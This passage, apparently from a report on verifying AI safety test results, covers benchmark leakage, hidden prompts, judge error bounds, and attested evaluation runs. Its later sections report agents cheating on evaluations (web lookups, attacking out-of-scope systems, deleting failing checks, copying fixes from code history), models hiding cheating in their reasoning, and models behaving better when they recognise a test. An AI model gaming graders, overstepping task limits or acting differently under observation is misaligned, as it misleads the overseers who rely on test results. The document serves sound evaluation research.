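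Several researchers have proposed methods that need no special hardware. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies commitments to the judge. Seven language models scored answers to 58 questions, once with the name of the model that wrote each answer hidden and once with it shown. Some scores rose when the name was shown. The evidence for this bias is weak, because across the two broad groups of questions only 3 of 36 pairings of a judge with the model that wrote the answer passed the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about two.

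Their remedy is sensible even if the bias is small. Each judge publishes a salted hash of its score before receiving the author's name, then reveals the score, so it can't adjust the score to suit the name. In the email challenge, a judge could commit to its 500 verdicts before receiving the name of the vendor whose agent it had judged. The commitment would not show that the judge lacked this information beforehand, because it might have identified the vendor from the agent's writing style or received the name from the vendor.

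Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want every reported number to come with a signed record of the run that produced it. They point out that conference checks test whether an author's code can produce results, not whether it produced the ones in the paper. To use their tool, K-Veritas, the author adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment. The tool hashes the code before and after the run, records everything the program prints, and measures processor and memory use every second. It then sends a single hash of the whole record to an outside service, which signs it with a key the author never holds.

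The record also gives the number of runs the author made with the tool, including failed and interrupted ones. A vendor that ran the email test ten times under K-Veritas could not present the best run as the only one, but it could hide nine of the runs by making them without the tool. Someone who controls the computer's operating system can also feed the tool false readings. Keita and Homan accept this but argue that the tool still makes cheating harder, because an author who can now invent a result in a text editor would have to run a real computation or tamper with the operating system.

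K-Veritas can also record an AI agent's actions in a hash chain. It commits to each action of a chosen kind, such as sending a message, before the action takes effect. This would suit the email test because the agent could not send a file without leaving an entry in the log. But if an outsider used the tool to test a model on the vendor's servers, the record would cover only the requests and replies and would not show which model had answered.

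A proof of inference is meant to fill that gap. The company returns a short mathematical proof with each reply, and the user checks it to confirm that a particular model produced the reply. Zero-knowledge proofs can do this without revealing anything about the weights, but according to Baser and colleagues, each one takes minutes per request for a large language model. TOPLOC is faster, but it requires the person checking to have the weights and repeat the computation.

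Baser and colleagues' own method adds about 1% to the company's computing time on LLaMA 2. As the model runs, the server commits to the intermediate numbers each layer produces. The user then picks some layers, and the server has to prove that its numbers for those layers match the commitment. Because the user checks only some layers, a wrong reply can get through, though with limited probability. The method also assumes that a trusted party has published the model, so it would help someone who rents an open model from an unknown server but not someone who doubts a vendor whose model is closed.

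| Method | What it can show | Whom an outsider has to trust | Use with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A file has not changed since a certain date | Whoever dated the hash | Yes, but it does not tie the file to a result |
| K-Veritas | A recorded run produced the numbers | The signing service and the computer's operating system | Only if the vendor runs it |
| Enclave | Particular files produced the result | The chip manufacturer and whoever verifies the attestation | Yes |
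| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced the reply | Whoever wrote the proof software | Yes, but slowly |
| TensorCommitments | A published model very probably produced the reply | Whoever set up the system | No |

An enclave is currently the most practical of these for a vendor that wants to keep its weights secret. A commitment takes almost no effort, though, and any challenge could start using one immediately.

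### A genuine run of a bad test

These methods help show that a test ran as declared, but not that it was a good test. If the email vendor runs its challenge in a flawless enclave with a judge that reads only the agent's last message, the chip may sign a result of 0 violations in 500 even though files left the company. The attestation would be genuine and would include the faulty judge's hash. Keita and Homan say the same of their own proposal, which can verify the numbers from a badly designed experiment as easily as from a good one.

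Attestation also doesn't remove the effect of chance. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases inside the enclave, and in 2.0% and 1.7% in two runs outside it. They attribute such differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. An attestation of any of the three figures would have been equally valid.

Mutual privacy protects the two parties from each other, but it offers much less to an outsider who trusts neither, and it makes the test's quality harder for outsiders to judge. In the pilot, the public saw neither the prompts nor the responses, so it could not tell whether the prompts were difficult or whether AVERI's grading was sound. Even if AVERI had announced zero violations with a perfect attestation, readers would have had to rely on AVERI's competence.

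An organiser can partly resolve this by revealing a random sample of the items after the test. It would commit to all 500 emails in a Merkle tree beforehand, and use a public random number afterwards to choose which to reveal, along with their transcripts and verdicts. If outsiders examine 20 and find nothing wrong, the zero-event formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share of faulty items or verdicts. With 60, the bound is about 5%. The organiser would have to write 60 new emails for the next challenge, but the other 440 would remain secret.

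## Hidden test prompts: the AILuminate safety benchmark

The double-blind pilot hid AVERI's prompts from Google because a developer that has seen a test can prepare for it. The prompts came from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that measures how often chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons launched version 1.0 on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons (2026) has since announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program to help companies verify that AI systems are reliable, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

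### Prompts and hazards

AILuminate sends a chatbot one prompt at a time and judges each reply by itself. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe 12 categories of hazard:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
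| Contextual | Sexual content, specialised advice |

A public standard defines what counts as a violation in each category. A reply may describe a violent crime, for example, but may not encourage or enable one. Some definitions are narrower than a buyer might expect. Medical advice generally counts as a violation only if it lacks a disclaimer, and annotators are not supposed to consider whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could therefore give incorrect medical advice with a disclaimer and still have no violations.

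MLCommons has about 24,000 prompts per language, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. Three outside suppliers wrote most of the prompts, and MLCommons randomly divided them between the two sets. It publishes a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request, but keeps the official set secret.

Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for harmful material outright. Others imitate someone who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitate an expert who adapts to the system's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues expect such a person to succeed much more often. In a side study for the project, the French company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. Even a perfect AILuminate result would therefore be weak evidence that a system can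 resist skilled attackers.

### The grades, and whether any system had no violations

MLCommons publishes grades on a five-level scale, and four of the levels depend on a reference rate. To set that rate, it takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores.

| Grade | Share of replies judged to be violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
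| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Even an "Excellent" rating allows 12 violations in 12,000 replies. If a system had none, the zero-event formula would give an upper bound on its violation rate of 0.025% overall and 0.3% for a single category. These bounds assume independent prompts, but suppliers could write several variants of one prompt, so the true bounds would be somewhat higher.

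No system on the official English list had zero violations. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades four of the 15 systems Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Since none earned Excellent, the judge must have found at least a dozen violations by each system.

The systems on that list date from 2024 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Newer models also fail hidden tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose test items are also private, reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of working against Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Those attempts were jailbreaks, so the rates are not comparable with AILuminate's grades.

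### Which system the grade describes

MLCommons treats the tested system as one fixed combination of model, filters, system prompt and settings. Any change that affects the replies makes it a different system. In the English results, for example, Mistral Large got a Fair by itself and a Good with a filter on its output.

A vendor that advertises a grade may not change the model's weights, its system prompt or its safety features, and must describe an altered system as untested. MLCommons says it will enforce this with technical checks and periodic declarations from vendors. It says it may permanently ban a system whose vendor breaks the rules, even by accident. It also plans to retest systems periodically to catch unannounced changes.

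MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* also limit what the vendor may tell the public. The vendor may state the overall grade only if MLCommons has published it, and must name the system, the language, the benchmark version and the date it looked up the result. If MLCommons has retired that version, the vendor must call the result obsolete. It may not publicise practice results, so a vendor with no violations in a practice run could not advertise "zero violations on AILuminate".

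The ban on publishing unofficial results prevents vendors from presenting their results on the practice prompts as official ones. But it has no exception for critics, so an independent researcher who found that a highly graded system did badly on the practice prompts would also break the rule by publishing the finding.

Vendors can also keep their systems out of the results. The French results page lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing, but whose makers either prohibited it or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. Readers can at least see from this that the results are incomplete.

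### What a gap between practice and official scores would show

MLCommons balanced the two prompt sets so that a system should score similarly on both. It does not appear to have published figures on how closely the scores agree. It asks vendors to get in touch if their grades differ significantly.

Such figures would help outsiders detect cheating and accidental overfitting. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) explains that a model should score the same on two sets, apart from chance, if they come from the same source and developers have never seen one of them. Suppose a system has no violations on the practice set and five on the official set. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 3% of the time, the same probability as for five violations in a rerun of the email test. More likely, the vendor trained on the practice prompts or tuned its filters to them.

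A small gap is less informative, because a vendor that has seen both sets can do equally well on both.

### How leakage produces a clean result

The most familiar form of leakage is training on the test items. Truong, Wang and colleagues recall in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. In a safety test, a model that has trained on the items may learn to refuse those particular requests. The email agent could refuse to send a file in response to any of the organiser's 500 emails, then send one when an attacker words the request differently.

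Rewording a published prompt can show whether this has happened. The newsletter aithos, in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes an experiment in which several models were given 200 variants of a published prompt about insider trading, all with the same meaning, 100 times each. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 had no violations on any variant, so its result did not depend on recognising the original wording. If a model had refused the original but complied with many of the variants, its zero violations on the original would have been misleading.

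MLCommons' licence forbids training on the practice prompts. But Ghosh and colleagues say they did not include canary text in version 1.0. Canary text is a distinctive string that a model is unlikely to know unless it trained on the file containing it. They also did not monitor the internet for leaked official prompts.

A vendor can also tune its system to a hidden test without seeing the test items. Suppose five of the organiser's 500 secret emails make the agent leak a file. The organiser lets the vendor retake the test as often as it likes and reports the number of violations each time. The vendor adds an instruction never to attach invoices, and keeps it because the count falls from five to four. After a few dozen experiments the count may reach zero, although most of the dangerous emails outside the test could still cause a leak.

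To limit this, MLCommons does not run the official test on demand, and it returns grades without a log of the failed prompts. A small improvement usually leaves the grade unchanged, so the vendor learns little from each run.

Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that repeated use has damaged some older benchmarks less than they expected. When researchers tested image-recognition models on new images, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the heavily reused originals. On Kaggle, public leaderboards have predicted the ranking on hidden data well. But a ranking can stay the same even if reuse has inflated every score, and a claim of zero violations depends on the score itself.

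Finally, prompts can leak during an earlier test, the risk the double-blind pilot addressed with an enclave. MLCommons sends the official prompts to wherever the system runs, which may be the vendor's own servers. Sculley and colleagues point out that even if the vendor lets testers turn off storage, every researcher who handles the prompts must follow the right procedure every time.

Under Sculley and colleagues' strict rule, the official English prompts counted as leaked the first time MLCommons sent them to a vendor. The leak does not invalidate the first result, because the model had already finished training. It does cast doubt on the results of later models from the same vendor, and the doubt grows with every round that uses the same prompts.

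### How long a hidden set stays hidden

MLCommons has set no expiry date for its official prompts, but it expects to replace some from time to time and record the changes in each new version. It keeps unused prompts in reserve as replacements and can also use them to check for leakage. Suppose a system has two violations on 1,000 old prompts and 15 on 1,000 new ones of the same difficulty. A split at least this uneven in favour of the old prompts would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time, so the old prompts have probably leaked.

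Secrecy prolongs a benchmark's useful life. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 benchmarks and concluded that every one with a low longevity score would last substantially longer if its organisers kept more of the material confidential.

Some competitions avoid the problem by using test items created after the entrants have finished. In the Konwinski Prize, a programming contest, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime. The organiser of the email test could write its 500 emails after the vendor has published a hash of its agent, so that nothing could leak before the test. But the organiser would have to write new emails for each round, and scores from different rounds would be harder to compare.

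If MLCommons released each retired set of prompts with the replies and the judge's verdicts, outsiders could look for mistakes without compromising the current test. MLCommons owns the prompts and has reserved the right to publish them. LiveBench, a benchmark of general ability, already releases its older questions and holds back the newest ones.

### The dispute over secrecy

Sculley and colleagues consider leakage the most important danger in testing generative AI. They think an organiser who can't have both should choose a test that resists leakage over one that others can reproduce. They argue that a fixed, published benchmark can't be safe from leakage, and that others should be able to repeat the procedure with new items each time. They work at Kaggle, which hosts contests of the kind they recommend, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their examples of leakage are convincing.

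Advocates of open benchmarks reply that outsiders cannot check a secret test for errors. As Truong and colleagues summarise this view, hidden parts can conceal bias, reduce oversight and favour companies with inside access, so organisers should deal with leakage by continually adding new items. Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes nearly all its prompts, along with the models' replies and the scores.

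Even careful testers make such errors. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used 13 hidden checks to find faults in programs written by AI. Two of the checks enforced requirements that were not part of the task. Gozel discovered these errors only after the experiment had finished, and disclosed them. Outsiders could not have found them in a secret benchmark.

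Each side has identified a different way that a result of zero violations could be misleading. A vendor can prepare more easily for an open test, and if the test is secret, outsiders may not be able to tell that the prompts were too easy or the judge too lenient.

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise in which a test's content stays private and its design is public. The content consists of the prompts, the answers, the rule for deciding whether a reply is correct, and the method for combining those decisions into a score. The design includes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They base the proposal on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

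AILuminate comes close to this compromise, since MLCommons publishes its definitions of violations, a sample of prompts and the grading formula. But there is less evidence that the test works, because outsiders cannot examine the judge and MLCommons has published little about the judge's accuracy. Truong and colleagues' proposal might not fix this, because it would keep the rule for judging replies private. An organiser that hides the judge should at least publish its error rates and let an independent auditor read a sample of the verdicts.

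Employees of AI vendors help develop AILuminate, which strengthens the case for an auditor. MLCommons responds that anyone can join the working group, that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts, and that nobody has much long-term incentive to cheat. The last point is weak because a vendor can profit from a good grade long before anyone discovers it was undeserved.

### How AILuminate judges replies

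AILuminate's judge is a group of language models. Some are safety models that MLCommons trained further on replies labelled by majority vote among three people. Others are general-purpose models given written instructions. MLCommons keeps the exact models and the method of combining their verdicts secret so that a vendor can't build the same judge into its product. A product with that judge built in could block every reply the judge would flag and get a perfect score, but users would still receive the harmful replies that the judge misses.

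Ghosh and colleagues write that they designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, and that it therefore raises many false alarms. They consider its errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in the scores, but they don't give a number for either error rate. An appendix to the paper contradicts the main text by listing a reliably low rate of false alarms among the safeguards already in place.

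False alarms could explain why no system earned an Excellent. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, a system with no violations would appear to have about 120 violations in 12,000 replies. False alarms affect the other grades less, because the same judge scored the reference models. People would have to read the flagged replies to tell which were real violations, and Ghosh and colleagues report that they do not check every flagged reply.

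### How missed violations change the bound

Missed violations are more serious for a claim of zero, because they can create one. Suppose the judge catches a share s of all violations. If the true violation rate is p, each attempt has a probability of p × s of producing a violation that the judge records. The chance that all n attempts look clean is therefore (1 − ps)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about

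p = 3 / (n × s).

For 1,000 prompts, the number in one AILuminate category, the bound changes as follows:

| Share of violations the judge catches | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean verdicts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 0.375% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 28% | 1.1% |

If a judge catches 80% of violations, 1,000 clean verdicts from it provide as much evidence as 800 from a perfect judge. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks, so 1,000 clean verdicts from it would give an upper bound of 0.39% on the violation rate.

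MLCommons argues that AILuminate has enough prompts to limit the effect of wrong verdicts. More prompts lower the bound but don't make the judge better at recognising violations. If the judge misses every violation of a certain kind, s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean verdicts gives a bound.

### When a system learns what the judge accepts

Gozel's experiment shows how badly a judge can fail when developers select for its approval. One language model wrote programs in batches of eight. Half of each program's score came from tests that the selection process could use, and half came from a second model acting as judge. The two highest-scoring programs became the starting point for the next batch. Although nobody tried to trick the judge, on one task 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored highly but failed the hidden checks.

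The task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch, but the winning program also merged ranges with a gap between them. The judge correctly described what the faulty line did and cited the line as a reason for full marks. A smaller, cheaper judge accepted only four of 96 faulty programs, apparently because it could solve the task itself.

One remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before it sees the one it is assessing. Gozel cites earlier research in which judges accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when they worked through the problem with the answer in view (the catch rate of about 28% in the last row of the table above), but only 1.2% when they committed to their own answer first. In Gozel's experiment, this eliminated the faulty high scorers on the merging task. On another task it increased them from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own answer was wrong.

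These were programming tasks, so the percentages don't apply to verdicts on harmful replies. But vendors can select for a safety judge's approval in much the same way. AILuminate's online practice test uses the same private judge as the official test and shows vendors how it classified individual prompts. A vendor that keeps whichever version of its chatbot gets the fewest flags may gradually select for replies that the judge wrongly passes. The judge would then catch a smaller share of that chatbot's violations than of other systems', and a bound calculated from its average error rate would be too low.

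### Checking the "safe" verdicts

When a test reports zero violations, every reply was judged safe, so people need to read a sample of the replies to check for missed violations. Ghosh and colleagues say that people rate a small percentage of replies to verify AILuminate's judge. How much this supports one system's zero depends on how many of that system's replies they read. If they read 100 chosen at random and find no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate from their reading alone is about 3%. They would have to read 800 and find none to match the 0.375% in the table.

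Measuring how many violations the judge catches takes less work. The organiser can collect 100 replies that people agree are violations, mix them with harmless ones and see how many of the violations the judge flags. If it flags 80, the best estimate of s is 80%, but the true share could be as low as about 72%. Using 72% raises the bound for 1,000 prompts from 0.375% to about 0.42%. The violations should resemble what the tested system would produce, since a judge that recognises a crude reply from an old model may miss a subtler one.

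Human readers also miss violations. MLCommons commissioned Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford, to have psychiatric experts label replies about suicide and self-harm, because experts may recognise dangerous replies that an ordinary annotator would mark as safe. Specialists should read the sample for categories like this.

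## Models that find the answers or recognise the test

Secrecy before a test does not stop an agent from finding the answers during it. AILuminate's chatbots could only reply to prompts, but an agent has tools. Suppose the organiser of the email test has left, on the computer where the agent runs, a list of which emails contain attacks. The agent could find this list and take special care with those emails. It would finish with 0 violations in 500 attempts, even though nobody had leaked anything to the vendor.

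### Cheating in cybersecurity tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often models try such shortcuts. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules that pursues the goal in a way the task should not permit. The label does not imply an intent to deceive.

In each task, a model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, for example by exploiting a security flaw. The rules limited what it could attack, and nobody prompted it to cheat. All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos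 Preview.

Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer. AISI had set up one task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model in that run wrote code, ran it on an outside service and tried to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

AISI found these cases by having a language model read the reasoning and actions in every run. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds. The rates also include failed attempts. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and as far as they know, cheating has not inflated any of those results.

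Two easier ways of detecting cheating worked poorly. When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Checking their written reasoning was not much better. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. A transcript of only what a model wrote is therefore weak evidence that it followed the rules, so the transcript has to include the commands as well.

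Cheating can also make a result almost meaningless. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. In one task, the model cheated by including code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

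The email test could have the same problem. If the agent read the list of attacks in 100 of its 500 attempts, the organiser could report 0 violations in 500, 0 in 400, or 100 in 500, depending on whether it counts those 100 attempts as safe, excludes them, or treats opening the list as a violation. The organiser should decide which before the test.

The danger extends beyond files left within a model's reach. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI broke into an outside site looking for benchmark answers, according to IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) and The Decoder.

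### The SWE-bench case

CAISI searched the transcripts of its earlier agent tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the work, divide the cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

| Test | What agents did | Share of transcripts with a successful cheat (lower bound) |
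|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removed the checks that were failing | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the target without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These percentages are far below AISI's, partly because they cover only cheating that worked. CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. For instance, every model in its Cybench transcripts tried at least once to guess an answer, and none succeeded.

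Other users of SWE-bench Verified discovered the best-known loophole. In each task, an agent must fix a bug in real open-source software, starting from the code as it stood before the bug was fixed. The software came with its change history, which could include later changes. An agent could search this history for the fix and copy it, even without an internet connection.

A copied fix passes the same checks as an original one, so no one could tell from the scores alone how much the loophole mattered. Outsiders could measure its effect on the leaderboard only because the transcripts were public. CAISI found in its own transcripts that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes but never at the official solution to the bug it was fixing.

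SWE-bench Pro, the test meant to replace SWE-bench Verified, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the older test increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro. Three months later, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) reported in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training at Poolside, their company, had improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. They traced the jump to the code history and to solutions on the web. Vaughan (2026) reports in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* that GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 percentage points lower on a version of SWE-bench Pro with controls against cheating than on the ordinary version.

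### Sharing transcripts without giving away the test

Transcripts contain the test items, so an organiser that publishes every transcript has no hidden test left. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and holding back the rest. An organiser that can't share any can still publish the exact test settings and explain how it reviewed the transcripts.

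The settings are worth publishing in any case. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The test's documentation did not specify a preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts that the others had posted. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in cybersecurity tests it allows only software installation and access to a list of approved sites.

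Checking a subset of transcripts has limits, as random replays do. If the email agent opened the list of attacks in three of its 500 attempts, 50 transcripts chosen at random would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of the three. CAISI also warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. It would be sensible to have a program check all 500 transcripts and outsiders read the random 50 to judge whether the program's verdicts were right.

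CAISI's own program combines ratings from several language models. Each reviewer model receives the transcript, the original score and the intended solution, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10 that cheating took place. CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them considerably more reliable, as did giving them examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Starting with reviewers that flagged too much also helped, because people can discard false alarms but never see cases that no reviewer flagged.

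Another method, which needs hardly any judgment, is to set tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so that any success must be a cheat. NIST describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built such versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no such trend in its tasks, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. An organiser could mix a few impossible tasks into a challenge to find out whether the test environment lets models get round the rules.

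### What outsiders found in EVMbench

When a test is open, outsiders can check its answers too. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026 to measure how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It consists of 120 flaws from 40 earlier security audits. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, examined it within two weeks of its release.

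EVMbench switches off web access during the test, so agents cannot look up the original audit reports. But most of those reports date from 2024 and 2025 and were already public, and the best models have training cutoffs between May and August 2025. Many of the answers were therefore probably in their training data.

OpenZeppelin then turned to the audits from after August 2025, which the models could not have memorised. In these alone, it found at least four flaws that EVMbench rated high severity but nobody could exploit. One was that a customer could cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. This is impossible because the first cancellation erases the owner's name from the order, and the program does not cancel orders without an owner.

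OpenZeppelin is developing its own AI security tools, so it has an interest in how people test them. But any programmer can check its objections, because they are specific and both the test and the contracts are public.

In a safety test, invalid items make a result of zero violations look stronger than it is. If 100 of the 500 emails asked the agent to send a file that didn't exist, the agent could not have broken the rule on those emails. Only 400 attempts would count, and the upper bound on the violation rate would rise from 0.6% to 0.75%.

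### When a model recognises a test

An agent can also keep its record clean without finding any answers, if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In late 2026, Gray Swan measured cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But according to OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. This may explain some of its low cheating rate.

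The most direct measurements come from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a safety test with how they behaved in comparable situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning it comes across while working. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

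All six models did worse in the test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a gap of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

This is the opposite of what most people fear, and it seems to depend on what the models guessed the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. A warning in a file looks much like an instruction planted by an attacker, so a model that is trying to ignore planted instructions may ignore the warning too.

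Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised their success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it. The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, and the study covered only six models. Still, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar effect in the open model Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

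Other studies have caught models behaving better under observation:

- In a joint study with Apollo Research, OpenAI trained two models not to withhold or distort information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of such behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, the rate went up again, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. When they added such thoughts, it went down.
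- Indian researchers gave ten older models a rule to follow and hinted either that someone might monitor the answers or that nobody would. The models followed the rule more often when they expected monitoring, by about 5 to 50 percentage points, as Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports.
- Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment. With an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a few days' work that its author calls tentative.

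### How recognition produces a true zero

A public challenge is easy for a model to recognise as a test. The organiser announces that it is testing resistance to prompt injection, and a stream of emails with hidden instructions clearly looks like such a test. By about the 500th email, HackMyClaw's assistant had inferred that it was probably in a security exercise.

Suppose the email agent recognises 95% of the test emails as a test and never breaks the rule on those. On the other 5%, it sends the file 2% of the time. In a test of 500 emails, only 25 could lead to a violation, and the chance that none does is about 60%. In that case, the vendor accurately reports 0 violations in 500. The judge missed nothing, the transcripts are complete, and an exact repetition would very likely give much the same result.

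In an office, attacks arrive among ordinary mail, and the agent may not recognise any of them. At a rate of 2%, 500 such attacks would produce about ten violations. The zero-event formula gives a bound of 0.6% for the test because it counts all 500 attempts as examples of how the agent behaves in use. Only the 25 attempts that the agent did not recognise are such examples, and 25 attempts without a violation give a bound of 11%. If the agent had recognised every email, the test would give no bound.

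### Checks for recognition

The obvious remedy is to make the test harder to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists what gives a test away to a capable model: inconsistent replies from its tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem meant to provoke a certain behaviour. In the email test, the giveaway might be an inbox where every message arrived in the same minute. The task itself may matter more than these details. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition in open models depended on whether the task was plausible rather than how realistic the scenario was.

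OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing what identifies the users, and having different models continue from the same point. When an agent calls a tool, another language model simulates the reply, using a copy of the files and what the tools actually returned. A mistake in a simulated reply can still reveal that the scenario is a test. Newer models may also recognise a scenario that earlier models did not, so an organiser can't assume that last year's test is still realistic.

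Comparing the test with records from real use is a better check because it does not depend on guessing what the model noticed. If people read 500 comparable emails from the agent's daily work and found five violations, chance would be unlikely to explain the vendor's zero. Such records do reveal problems that tests miss. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading oversight and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal access to one of its models after seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had not caught, then built new tests from the incidents.

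The vendor holds these records, however, and they contain customers' mail, so an outsider will usually need an auditor to read them. The comparison is also less exact than a test, since real users set different tasks and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehaviour. A very rare violation may take months to appear. The comparison can still show whether the test is informative at all. In OpenAI's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to rank them even though its rates were inaccurate.

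The third check is to search the transcripts for remarks about a test, a grader or a trap. The organiser can then calculate a second bound from the attempts without any. If 400 of the 500 transcripts contain such remarks, 100 attempts remain, and the bound is 3%.

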